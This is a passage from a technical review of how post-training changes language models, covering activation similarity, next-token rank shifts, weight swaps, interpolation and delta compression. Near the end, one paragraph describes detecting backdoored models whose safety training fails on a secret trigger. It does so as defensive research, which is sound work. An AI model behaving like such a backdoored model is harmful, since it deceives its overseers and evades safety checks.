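| Barlow Twins (contrastive) | 0.369 | 0.345 |
| Next-sentence prediction | 0.581 | 0.304 |

The larger model changed more on three objectives and less on two. For masked tokens, nearly all of the extra change is at the last two depths. The larger model changed much less on next-sentence prediction, probably because BERT has a separate output head for this task, and in BERT-base that head started out badly biased on Billa's data and needed a large correction.

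BERT is an old encoder that fills in gaps in text, so these figures are a poor guide to chat models. They are still useful because Billa kept the data, the base learning rate and the number of training passes the same across model sizes. With these fixed, the larger model's activations did not reliably change less than the smaller model's.

### Equal steps in every layer

Gradients are often larger near the output, so the rise in activation change might just reflect larger weight changes there. Billa tested this with an *equal-step* control, which rescales each layer's update after every optimizer step to a norm of 0.001 times the norm of that layer's weights, without changing the update's direction. If the activations still change more towards the output, unequal step sizes can't be the reason.

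The next table shows the next-token prediction results. The last two columns show the Procrustes distances averaged over the seven depths, where Billa lists them. In parallel blocks, attention and the MLP take the same residual stream as input.

| Model | Blocks | Slope, standard | Slope, equal steps | Mean change, standard | Mean change, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
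| GPT-2 medium | sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Pythia-160M | parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| CodeGen-350M | parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| OPT-1.3B | sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 | – | – |
| Pythia-1.4B | parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 | – | – |

OPT-125M and GPT-2 keep their slopes, so in these models activation drift can grow with depth without larger steps in the upper layers, as the toy case predicts. In Pythia-160M, the slope vanishes. Billa at first links this difference to the type of block, but the pattern reverses in the larger models, where Pythia-1.4B has a clearly positive slope and OPT-1.3B has a third of OPT-125M's slope. Two sizes per family are too few to tell whether this is a trend or variation between models.

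The control affected the total amount of change as well as the balance between layers. Billa chose the factor of 0.001 to produce about as much total change as ordinary training, but by the listed distances the equal-step runs changed the activations roughly two to five times as much. Pythia-160M, the model that lost its slope, changed the most. Its distances are 0.37 at depth 0.10, 0.96 at depth 0.40 and 0.48 at the output, so its slope is zero despite a large peak in the middle. A weaker version of the control, matched to the standard run in total change, might have left Pythia-160M with a positive slope.

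Equal steps don't guarantee an equal ε at the end of training either, because a layer whose steps point in more consistent directions ends up further from its starting point. Over the 15,625 steps of the OPT and Pythia runs, steps in random directions would add up to an ε of about 0.125, and partly aligned steps would add up to much more. Billa doesn't report the final weight distances.

Other objectives gave different results. With SimCSE, the slope fell to zero or below in all four decoder models, probably because the gradients in the early layers were close to zero and rescaling them amplified what was mostly noise. BERT-base kept its slope on all four objectives tested.

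None of the 240 runs used instruction tuning. The closest runs used next-token prediction on Wikipedia sentences, while supervised fine-tuning uses the same objective on conversations. Billa also found that, in eight of nine models, slopes tend to be steeper for objectives whose gradients at the last layer differ more from those of pretraining. Preference training and reinforcement learning differ from pretraining in both objective and data, so they might produce steeper slopes than Billa's next-token runs, but that is a guess.

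### Models after real post-training

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) followed three models of about 8 billion parameters through two stages of training. The first was *mid-training* on some 27 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, code, science and chat data. This stage falls between pretraining and the usual post-training but includes much of what instruction tuning teaches. The second was reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. At each stage, they ran the same 200 texts of each kind through the models, averaged the activations over each text, and computed CKA layer by layer.

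Mid-training clearly changed the activations, but the location of the change varied. The table gives the lowest scores Runwal and colleagues describe between each base model and its mid-trained version.

| Model | Input | CKA | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | school mathematics | 0.63 | last layer (40) |
| Granite 3.3 8B | Wikipedia or web text | 0.89 | last layer (40) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | web text | 0.71 | layer 29 of 32 |
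| Nemotron-H 8B | school mathematics | 0.41 | layer 48 of 52 |

The score recovers to about 0.90 at the last layer in Llama 3.1, and to about 0.75 in Nemotron-H, which mixes attention with state-space layers. The largest change is therefore near the output in all three models, but only in Granite is it at the last layer. The score can recover because later layers can cancel part of the difference they inherit from earlier ones, or add so much to the residual stream that the difference matters less.

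Reinforcement learning hardly changed the activations. CKA between the mid-trained and final models stayed at 0.999 or above in every layer, for every model and kind of text. The weights barely changed either. In Granite 3.3, the relative weight change was 0.0003 for reinforcement learning, compared with 0.175 for mid-training.

Another reinforcement learning experiment had a very different outcome. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) trained the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics. On mathematics problems, CKA between the original and trained models stayed above 0.9 in all layers. On requests that called for a tool the model didn't have, such as a restaurant lookup, it fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers. The change was therefore largest on inputs unlike the training data, and in layers far from the output.

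Yin and colleagues interpret this as reinforcement learning preserving what it trains on and disrupting the rest, but a result in their appendix complicates that reading. After training on tool use instead of mathematics, CKA fell to between 0.86 and 0.88 in the first few layers on both kinds of input, with little difference between them. The appendix also compares the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, and both change much as the stream does. This fits the idea that the differences are inherited, because once the stream has changed, every block that reads it produces different outputs, whether or not the block's own weights changed.

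The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because they used different starting points, training data and prompts. Yin and colleagues don't explain how they combined token positions or whether both models were given the same text, which makes their scores harder to interpret. If each model was given its own answers, some of the difference would come from the text rather than the models.

### Amplification in Qwen2.5

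Wang measured how differences build up by putting base layers into a chat model and comparing its activations with those of the unmodified chat model on 100 inputs. This gave an *amplification factor*, α, for each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. In both models, α spikes at the first layer, stays between 0.7 and 2.2 through the interior, and spikes again in the last two to six layers. The unstable stretch at the end is wider in the 3B model, where it covers layers 30 to 35 of 36.

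Wang concludes that differences grow at most linearly through the interior of the network. That can't follow if α is the length of the difference after a layer divided by its length before, because repeating a factor of 1.2 over 24 layers would multiply a difference by 79, and repeating a factor of 2 would multiply it by nearly 17 million. Linear growth would be compatible with some other definition of α, such as the measured difference divided by the sum of the layers' separate effects, but Wang gives no formula.

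The shapes of the two curves still suggest that the ends of the network react most strongly to a swap between base and chat weights, and they show no sign that the larger model is more stable. But without a formula, α can't be converted into an amount of drift or compared with Billa's distances.

None of these four studies shows how the effect of instruction tuning varies with model size. Billa compared models of different sizes but did not study instruction tuning, and the totals for the larger models are missing. Runwal and colleagues and Yin and colleagues studied post-trained models, but only at about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Measuring Llama 2 at all three sizes, as outlined earlier, would fill this gap.

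### Comparing features instead of vectors

CKA and Procrustes distance measure only how much the activations changed, while dictionary methods are meant to identify what changed. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large set of directions, called features, and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. If an autoencoder trained on the base model reconstructs the chat model's activations as well as the base model's, the chat model probably still uses the same features. A *crosscoder* is trained on both models at once and gives each feature one direction per model. If a feature's direction in the base model has almost no length, post-training may have added that feature.

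Reconstruction error is an insensitive measure of drift, though. Suppose an autoencoder misses 20 per cent of the variance in the base model's activations, and post-training adds a difference one-tenth the length of the residual stream vector, in directions the autoencoder doesn't cover. The difference contributes only 1 per cent of the variance, so the share missed rises from 20 to about 21 per cent. The autoencoder can therefore still transfer successfully when the relative residual difference is 0.1.

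Comparing model sizes is also difficult because a dictionary of fixed size that covers a small model's activations well may miss more of a larger model's. An increase in apparently new features could then reflect gaps in the dictionary rather than stronger post-training. Controlling for this would require dictionaries with the same reconstruction error on each base model.

### Prompts, templates and token positions

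The choice of text alone can change the result as much as the choice of model. In Granite 3.3, switching from Wikipedia to mathematics lowers CKA at the last layer from 0.89 to 0.63. In Llama 3.1, the minimum CKA is instead lower on web text (0.71) than on mathematics (0.78). In Billa's check on BERT-base, replacing 290 mathematical and relational probe texts with Wikipedia sentences changed the slope for masked tokens from 0.265 to 0.207, but the order of the five objectives stayed the same. Rankings may therefore depend less on the choice of text than the measured values do.

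The chat template also complicates the comparison, whether or not it is used. If the prompts include it, part of the measured drift comes from how the base model handles markers it may never have seen. If they omit it, the chat model receives text in a format that its post-training may hardly have covered, and behaviour that depends on the markers may not appear.

Averaging over positions can hide a change that matters. Suppose post-training moves the vector at the last position of a 100-token prompt by its own length and leaves the other 99 vectors unchanged. The relative difference is 1 at the last position, but in the average vector it is only about 0.01 if all the vectors point in roughly the same direction, or about 0.1 if they are unrelated. Chat training probably has the most effect at the last position before an answer, because the model has to start replying there instead of continuing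 the user's text.

The averaged scores in *PRISM* therefore can't rule out a larger change at a few positions, even where CKA is above 0.999. Separate figures for the template markers, the user's message and the answer would show whether drift is spread across the text or limited to a few tokens. They would also make model sizes easier to compare, because a fixed set of markers takes up the same number of positions in a 7B model's prompt as in a 70B model's, while the models' answers may differ in length.

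## How next-token predictions shift, and whether larger models shift less

Changes in the weights and the residual stream affect what the user sees only by changing the next-token probabilities. In 2023, Lin and colleagues measured how those probabilities change in chat models with 7 billion parameters. Later researchers applied the method to models with up to 70 billion parameters and confirmed that most tokens stay the same, but revised the account of which ones change and why.

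### Base ranks at 7 billion parameters

Base rank measures the shift. It is the rank the base model gives each token of the chat model's answer. A position is unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is above 3.

Take an invented example. A user asks for the capital of Peru, and the chat model answers "Great question! The capital is Lima."

| Chat model's token | Base model's top token | Base rank | Class |
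|---|---|---|---|
| Great | Lima | 60 | shifted |
| question | question | 1 | unshifted |
| ! | ! | 1 | unshifted |
| The | Lima | 2 | marginal |
| capital | capital | 1 | unshifted |
| is | of | 2 | marginal |
| Lima | Lima | 1 | unshifted |
| . | . | 1 | unshifted |

Five of the eight tokens are unshifted, two are marginal and one is shifted. On its own, the base model would have answered "Lima" straight away. After "Great", it mostly continues as the chat model does.

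On 1,000 real instructions, Lin and colleagues found that 77.7 per cent of Llama 2 7B Chat's tokens were unshifted, 14.5 per cent marginal and 7.8 per cent shifted. They also compared Mistral 7B with its instruct version, and Llama 2 7B with Vicuna 7B v1.5, another chat model trained from it. Across all three pairs, they report that 5 to 7 per cent of tokens were shifted, which doesn't quite fit the 7.8 per cent for Llama 2 Chat.

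Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat share a base model, but Vicuna had only supervised fine-tuning, while Llama 2 Chat also had reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their shares of shifted tokens are still similar, so two quite different training methods can produce about the same amount of token drift at one size.

The most frequently shifted tokens included "However", "cannot", "Here", "To", the start of "Remember", greetings and apologies. Names, numbers and other factual content mostly did not shift. Lin and colleagues concluded that post-training mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant, and that its knowledge comes from pretraining.

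Lists of frequently shifted tokens are weak evidence of which words tend to shift, because a common word can appear on such a list even if it rarely shifts. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The word "the" was among the most frequent tokens at positions where the predictions changed a lot, but the predictions hardly changed at the great majority of its occurrences. Whether a token shifts depends more on its context than on the word itself.

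Content words can shift too. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the models predict the word after "two American comic book" in an answer about the creators of Superman. The base model gives "writers" 58 per cent and "artists" 13 per cent, while the chat model gives "artists" 48 per cent and "writers" 45 per cent. The position counts as marginal because "artists" ranks third in the base model, but the KL divergence is about 0.44, which is large for one token.

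### Disagreement where the base model is uncertain

In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) applied the same classes to Llama 2 70B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 7B, each paired with its chat model. They used 200 questions each from GSM8K, MMLU and the instructions that Lin and colleagues collected. They then grouped positions by the base model's certainty, measured as the probability of its top token.

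On GSM8K, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 70B nearly always agree on the next token when the base model is very certain, and they agree less often as its certainty falls. They disagree more than 90 per cent of the time when the base model's top token has a probability below 0.1. The base model gives its top token a probability below 0.5 at only 11 per cent of all positions, but these include over 80 per cent of the positions where the two versions disagree.

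Fei and colleagues take this to mean that base models are uncertain about the tokens that post-training teaches. That may be true, but the pattern would appear even if post-training had no particular target. In a flat distribution, the top tokens have nearly equal probabilities, so a slight change in their scores can reorder them. Also, if a base model is well calibrated, a token with a probability below 0.1 is the wrong guess more than 90 per cent of the time on any ordinary text.

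A large base model's confidence can be used to decide when to draw on a small chat model. Fei and colleagues generate text with the base model but take the next word from the chat model wherever the base model's top probability drops below a threshold (0.3 or 0.4, depending on the family). This changes about 10 per cent of the tokens. Averaged over eleven benchmarks, Llama 2 70B with help from the 7B chat model scores 57.9, above the 70B chat model's 56.7. Gemma 2 27B with help from the 2B chat model scores 70.3, below the 74.4 of its own chat version.

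### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Most recent token-level comparisons concern training for reasoning. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model generates several answers to a problem and training raises the probability of the tokens in answers that score above the group's average. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning problems derived from computer programs. The table shows their shares alongside those for Llama 2 Chat.

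| Starting model | Further training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (base) | Meta's chat post-training | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Post-trained model, 4B or 8B | supervised fine-tuning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Post-trained model, 4B or 8B | GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning shifted more than 25 times as many tokens as GRPO did. The first two rows are similar only by coincidence. Zhang and colleagues started from models that had already been post-trained (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1), so their shares describe a second round of training. They don't say which of the three models the shares come from.

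The gap between the methods is also partly due to their training settings, which favored larger changes under supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.000005 for about 1,500 steps, while GRPO used 0.000001 for about 190 steps, although one GRPO step can contain several weight updates. GRPO also had a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Other studies also find that reinforcement learning shifts predictions less than supervised fine-tuning does. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B with each method and found large changes at far more positions after supervised fine-tuning. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports lower KL divergence and fewer rank shifts after reinforcement learning, on tasks with and without reasoning. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds sparse changes with three reinforcement-learning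 algorithms, including GRPO. Most of the weight-level comparisons described earlier also show less change after reinforcement learning.

A possible explanation is where the training data come from. Reinforcement learning can only reward tokens the model has sampled, and the model hardly ever samples a token with a probability of 0.0001. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of whatever token appears in the training answer, even if the model ranked it 500th.

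Reinforcement-learning recipes also differ in how much they shift next-token predictions. Meng and colleagues measured the shift with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a symmetric measure that averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint and ranges from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69. The divergence was close to zero at over 98 per cent of positions after SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe with fairly strict limits, and at just over 83 per cent after DAPO, a variant with looser limits. Both runs started from Qwen2.5-32B, so model size can't explain the difference.

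DAPO constrains training less tightly, partly by setting a higher cap on how much one update may raise a token's probability. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, lowering the cap from 28 to 20 per cent reduced the number of positions where predictions clearly changed, but made the largest changes larger. Longer training also increased the divergence, mostly at the small share of positions where it was already high.

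This measurement exaggerates how sparse the changes are, because Meng and colleagues kept just enough of the most probable tokens to reach a total probability of 70 per cent before comparing two distributions. If the base model gives a token 0.71 and the trained model gives it 0.99, only that token is kept from each, and the divergence is zero. If one other token held the remaining probability in both models, the divergence between the full distributions would be about 0.09. Meng and colleagues repeated the analysis with other cut-offs and with estimates of the full distributions, and the changes were still sparse.

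Changing a small share of tokens can still greatly affect accuracy. Meng and colleagues let the base model answer competition mathematics problems but used the SimpleRL model's token wherever the two models' next-token distributions differed enough. Replacing about 38 tokens per answer, or 3.9 per cent, raised accuracy from 8 to over 25 per cent, the SimpleRL model's own level. In the opposite experiment, inserting about 29 base-model tokens into each of the SimpleRL model's answers lowered accuracy back to 8 per cent. Reproducing DAPO's larger gain took more replacements, about 280 per answer.

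### Shifts along the answer

In the 7B pairs, drift is largest at the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues report that the average base rank falls below 5 soon after the fifth token, that KL divergence keeps falling, and that the base model's probability for the chat model's token approaches 1 near the end of the answer. This fits the earlier point that an assistant-like opening gives the base model an example to continue.

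Meng and colleagues found the same high start in Qwen2.5-32B, but also a modest rise at the end, which they connect to how the model formats its final answer and when it stops. They divided each position by the length of the answer, whereas Lin and colleagues counted tokens from the start. Counting from the start can hide a rise at the end, because it averages the last tokens of short answers with the middle of long ones. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025), which uses base ranks with the same cut-off of 3, warns against absolute positions for this reason.

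Answer length also affects the overall share of shifted tokens. Suppose 5 of the first 10 tokens shift, and 4 per cent of the rest. The share is then 13 per cent for a 50-token answer and 5 per cent for a 400-token answer. A larger chat model that writes longer answers would therefore appear to have shifted less, even if nothing else about it differed.

### The prompt and the choice of text

If the two models get different prompts, the measured shift includes the effect of the prompt. Lin and colleagues gave Llama 2 Chat its official template, with a system prompt that asks for helpful, respectful and harmless answers. They gave the base model only plain headings for the query and the answer. Some of the shifts towards "cannot" or "However" may therefore come from the system prompt rather than the weights.

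Running both models with both prompts is a better check than giving both the official template, which would bring back the problem of unfamiliar markers. The difference between the chat model's predictions under the two prompts shows how much the prompt contributes. This check is worth doing at every size, since a larger base model may need less guidance to start answering like an assistant. Its drift would then look smaller in the opening tokens, where most of the shifts are.

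The other artefact comes from scoring only text that the chat model wrote. Lin and colleagues describe a case in which Mistral 7B Instruct wrongly denied that Facebook had changed its name, while the base model, prompted with three sample answers, gave the correct new name. The usual scoring would give the base model the opening "No, Facebook", after which it would probably predict the rest of the denial easily, so an entirely wrong answer could contain only one shifted token.

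Whether this is a flaw depends on the question. If the chat model samples its answers instead of decoding them greedily, the KL divergences at all positions add up, on average, to the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers. An average of 0.05 per token adds up to 10 over 200 tokens, which would make a typical answer about 22,000 times as probable under the chat model as under the base model. To learn what the base model would do on its own, researchers have to score text that the base model wrote, or let the two models take turns as Meng and colleagues did.

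### Comparing model sizes

These measurements cover a wide range of sizes, but the model family, training recipe and text also vary with size. Lin and colleagues' three main pairs are all at 7B. Fei and colleagues measured one pair per family, at 7B, 27B and 70B. Zhang and colleagues worked at 4B and 8B. Meng and colleagues mainly studied Qwen2.5-32B, but also analyzed a 7B, an 8B and a 24B model from other model lines.

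Llama 2 comes closest to allowing a comparison between sizes within one family. At 7B, 7.8 per cent of tokens shifted. For 70B, Fei and colleagues' threshold gives an upper limit. If over 80 per cent of shifted positions are among the 11 per cent of all positions with low certainty, shifted positions make up at most 0.11 / 0.8, or about 14 per cent, of the total. The share at 70B could therefore be higher or lower than at 7B. The tasks also differ, since the 70B limit applies to school mathematics and the 7B figure comes from general instructions.

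Some evidence suggests that post-training moves small and large models towards similar tokens. Fei and colleagues looked at positions where a large chat model's token was shifted relative to its own base model, and checked whether that token was among the small chat model's top three predictions. On GSM8K, it was in 83 per cent of cases for Llama 2 (7B and 70B) and 88 per cent for Gemma 2 (2B and 27B), but only 38 per cent for OLMo (1B and 7B). These figures compare the direction of the shifts, not their number at each size.

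Even a clear rise in agreement with size would be hard to interpret, because larger base models predict text with lower loss, and for a well-calibrated model lower loss means more certainty on average. Suppose that for both a small and a large model, the base and chat versions agree at 98 per cent of positions where the base model's top probability is at least 0.5, and at 60 per cent of the rest. If 75 per cent of the small model's positions are in the first group, overall agreement is 88.5 per cent. If 89 per cent of the large model's positions are, as for Llama 2 70B on GSM8K, overall agreement is 93.8 per cent. Disagreement is nearly halved in the large model, even though post-training changed predictions equally often within each group at both sizes.

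A hypothetical example with three tokens, A, B and C, shows how KL divergence and base rank can lead to opposite conclusions. A model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. In this example, post-training raises only B's logit.

| Model | Base probabilities (A, B, C) | Increase in B's logit | Chat probabilities (A, B, C) | Base rank | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
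| Small | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.397, 0.524, 0.079 | 2 | 0.03 |
| Large | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.856, 0.125, 0.019 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Large | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 2.0 | 0.596, 0.391, 0.013 | 1 | 0.37 |

In the last row, post-training changed the logit four times as much in the large model as in the small one, and the KL divergence is about 12 times as high. Yet by base rank, the large model's token is unshifted and the small model's is marginal, because B's logit must rise by 2.42 for B to overtake A in the large model but by only 0.22 in the small one. KL divergence also depends on the model's certainty, since the same increase of 0.5 gives a lower value in the large model.

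At positions where DAPO clearly changed the next-token distribution (a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.1), the trained model's top token was also the base model's top token about 30 per cent of the time, and was among the base model's top three over 80 per cent of the time. Classifying positions by base rank would therefore count fewer than a fifth of them as shifted.

A fair comparison of Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B would therefore use the same human-written text at every size and group the predictions by how certain the base model was. It would then report agreement and KL divergence between the base and tuned models for each group. If the larger pairs still agreed more within each group, the greater certainty of their base models could not explain the difference.

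## Whether a small weight change means a small change in function

Much of the interest in weight drift comes from the inference that if post-training moved the weights by only 1 or 2 per cent, the chat model presumably still works much as the base model does. Anyone who reads a small ε as a sign that post-training kept the base model's mechanisms relies on this inference, whether they attribute the small ε to the model's size or to the recipe. Several experiments test it, some by mixing base and chat weights and others by looking for the parts of the delta that change behaviour.

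### Base layers in a chat model

Wang replaced layers of each chat model with the base model's layers and reran four multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the scores on MMLU and ARC-Challenge (school science questions).

| Pair | Layers replaced | MMLU, chat | MMLU, after swap | ARC, chat | ARC, after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32 of 32 | 61.1 | 61.5 | 59.3 | 51.7 |
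| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 of 36 | 65.5 | 65.0 | 48.1 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 of 28 | 72.9 | 74.1 | 51.0 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 of 32 | 67.7 | 65.0 | 51.7 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24 of 24 | 45.8 | 46.7 | 33.9 | 32.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 of 26 | 56.9 | 51.7 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 of 28 | 62.3 | 61.0 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 of 16 | 48.3 | 39.9 | 37.8 | 36.1 |

Five of the eight pairs keep at least 94 per cent of the chat model's score on every benchmark. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, all eight keep at least 96 per cent.

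This is weaker evidence than it looks that post-training barely changed the function of the layers. In the first five rows, every layer comes from the base model, and only the embeddings, the final normalisation and the output matrix come from the chat model. The test therefore comes close to comparing the base model with the chat model on benchmarks where base models already do well. Liu and colleagues warn about this problem in their results. Llama 2 7B averages 60.5 on four such benchmarks before Meta's chat training and 59.8 after it. When the base model does as well as the chat model, a benchmark can't show whether the effects of the training survived the swap.

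The exceptions are more informative. Mistral has the smallest ε of the eight pairs, yet it loses 7.6 points on ARC, more than any other pair. Llama 3.2 1B loses 8.4 points on MMLU after a swap of only six layers, which leaves 83 per cent of the chat model's score. (The paper's abstract gives 87 to 91 per cent as the range for the weak results, which doesn't cover this one.)

Wang also had two of the hybrid models, with all layers taken from the base model, write free answers to 12 prompts, and compared these with the chat model's answers. BLEU and ROUGE-L, two measures of word overlap that run from 0 to 1, were 0.50 and 0.42 for Qwen2.5 3B and 0.44 and 0.23 for Mistral. None of the answers matched exactly. Wang describes them as coherent and factually correct, but Mistral's continued the text instead of keeping the format of an assistant's reply. A weight change of about 1 per cent or less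 had therefore made Mistral answer like an assistant. Twelve prompts are too few to estimate how often the format is lost, and overlap scores don't measure whether an answer follows its instruction.

### Models between base and chat

Another test uses models on the straight line between the two sets of weights. For a layer with base weights B and chat weights C, Wang set the weights to (1 − t) · C + t · B and raised t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Each resulting model predicted 24 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens. The loss, in nats, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability of the correct next token. If the loss rises along the line, there is a barrier between the two models. The table gives the largest rise above the loss at t = 0.

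| Starting model (t = 0) | Worst single layer | All layers together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B chat | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B chat | 0.002 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B chat | 0.006 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 2.76 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 6.52 | 7.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 9.09 | 6.73 |

In the first four pairs, the loss falls steadily towards the base end, where it is 0.04 to 0.09 nats lower, so the base layers give the correct token a probability about 4 to 9 per cent higher. This is evidence for compatibility, because averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces a network that doesn't work. However, the loss measures how well the model predicts Wikipedia, which a base model learns to do in pretraining. A chat model could therefore lose all its instruction following as its weights move towards the base weights without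 any increase in this loss.

In Llama 3.2 1B, by contrast, the first layer has a barrier of about 0.15 nats and the last layer one of about 2.76 nats, while the loss stays flat or falls along the paths of the other fourteen. When all layers move together, the loss rises from 3.22 at the chat end to 5.91 at the base end. The loss here is highest at the base end, whereas a barrier usually means a rise in loss between two good models. This is odd because a base model should predict Wikipedia well.

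The likely explanation is that the base end isn't quite the base model. Wang interpolated the layers, so the embeddings, final normalisation and output matrix presumably stayed at their chat values, and the base model's last layer may not fit them. The Math and Coder runs support this. Their base end uses the layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which predicted Wikipedia better than the chat layers did in the chat pair. Combined with the specialised models' other weights, the same layers do about 7 nats worse. Running the complete base checkpoint of Llama 3.2 1B on the same passages would show whether this explanation is right.

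The two layers of Llama 3.2 1B with barriers have the highest ε, but they changed only slightly more than the rest. The size of the weight change therefore gives no reason to expect a barrier of 2.76 nats in one layer and none in its neighbours.

### Large distances, small distances and direction

Wang's shuffling of the MLP block lowered its cosine similarity with the chat model's block to about 0.002 without changing its function. Shuffling attention heads, along with the matching rows and columns of the surrounding matrices, also left what the block computes unchanged, although it lowered the cosine similarity from at least 0.999 to between 0.07 and 0.15 in three models.

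These tests prove that a large distance need not mean a changed function. The inference from low drift runs in the opposite direction, from a small distance to an unchanged function, and a counterexample to it would be a small delta with a large effect. Such deltas are certainly possible. By the earlier formula for the smallest sufficient change, a delta concentrated on a single input direction changes the output for that input by a fraction

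r ≈ ε√n.

r is 0.90 for a matrix as wide as the residual stream of Qwen2.5 7B (n = 3,584) and an ε of 0.015. A random delta of the same norm would change the output by 1.5 per cent. Deltas with the same norm can therefore differ by a factor of 60 in how much they change the output.

BitDelta is a practical example of direction mattering more than distance. The earlier estimate of its compression error, with Llama 2 7B's ε of 0.052, puts the compressed model about 0.03 from the chat model and 0.04 from the base model, almost midway between the two. Yet in conversation it is nearly indistinguishable from the chat model.

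| Llama 2 Chat | MT-Bench, original | MT-Bench, one-bit delta |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.56 | 6.47 |
| 13B | 6.98 | 6.95 |
| 70B | 7.12 | 7.06 |

Liu and colleagues report no MT-Bench scores for the base models, so the share of the improvement that survives is unknown.

*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) helps explain why such a crude copy works. For small edits, the change in loss is roughly the sum, over all weights, of the edit multiplied by the gradient of the loss. If m is the mean absolute value of the entries in the delta D, BitDelta changes each entry by (m − |D|) · sign(D). The factors m − |D| add up to zero over the matrix, so the errors mostly cancel if each gradient, multiplied by the sign of its delta entry, is uncorrelated with the entry's size. They don't always cancel, and the paper lists BitDelta among the edits that lower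 performance, which fits the results for mathematics and code models in *Delta-CoMe*.

An example from Liu and colleagues shows that a very small weight change can affect how well a model follows instructions. They asked a compressed version of Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, for a casual advertising slogan of fewer than ten words. The model wrote a long, formal sentence with untuned scales, but a catchy slogan that was only slightly too long once the scales were tuned. The two versions have the same signs in every delta entry and differ only in one scale per matrix, or 224 numbers in a model of this shape. This is only one example, but a multiple-choice benchmark would miss this kind of difference.

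### Singular directions and new behaviour

If direction matters, it is natural to look for new behaviour in the directions in which a delta acts most strongly. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) decomposed the deltas of the attention output and MLP down matrices in each layer. They kept the 20 leading output directions of each delta, then measured the cosine between these directions and the model's activations. An unusually high or low cosine suggests that the input has triggered something that fine-tuning added.

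The clearest test used models with a backdoor, whose safety training stops working when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. In fully fine-tuned models, the method flagged 93 to 100 per cent of responses to triggered prompts and wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of responses to ordinary ones. A backdoored model may behave normally whenever the trigger is absent, so its average score on benchmark questions would not reveal the change.

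Zhong and Raghunathan then applied the method to the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model and, for each direction, collected those with the highest and lowest cosines. GPT-5.1 summarised what these conversations had in common. The table compares how often two themes appear in the summaries with how the models behave.

| | OLMo | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
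|---|---|---|---|
| Directions that mention emoji | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Answers with emoji, of 50 where they would suit | 26% | 50% | 6% |
| Directions that mention steps | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Answers to 30 competition problems that use "first" | 30% | 77% | 70% |

Qwen stands out on both measures for emoji, and OLMo for its lack of step-by-step answers. Otherwise the two measures match only loosely. Llama, for example, has more emoji directions than OLMo but uses far fewer emoji. Because these tests compare chat models with each other and don't run the same prompts on the base models, they can't establish that post-training introduced the habits.

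OLMo's training data are public, so the directions can also be checked against them. Emoji appear in about 0.1 per cent of sampled post-training examples, which is consistent with the single emoji direction. But mathematics makes up 5 to 8 per cent of the examples and only 1.5 per cent of the directions, and political content makes up 2 to 4 per cent of the examples but has no direction. Zhong and Raghunathan reply that examples in the data need not change behaviour, and point to OLMo's score of 8.5 per cent on GSM8K. That is plausible, but it makes the method hard to refute, because any missing direction could mean that the model didn't learn the material.

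The leading directions may contribute very little to ε. In a square delta of width 3,584 that resembled noise, the top 20 directions would hold about 2 per cent of the squared norm. They also lack some of what a chat model needs. The low-rank copies of Llama 2 7B Chat's delta that did badly on mathematics also did worse on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues report scores of 5.85 with 128 directions and 4.99 with 16. The leading directions can therefore reveal a behaviour that also depends on many other directions.

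### Moving single components from chat to base

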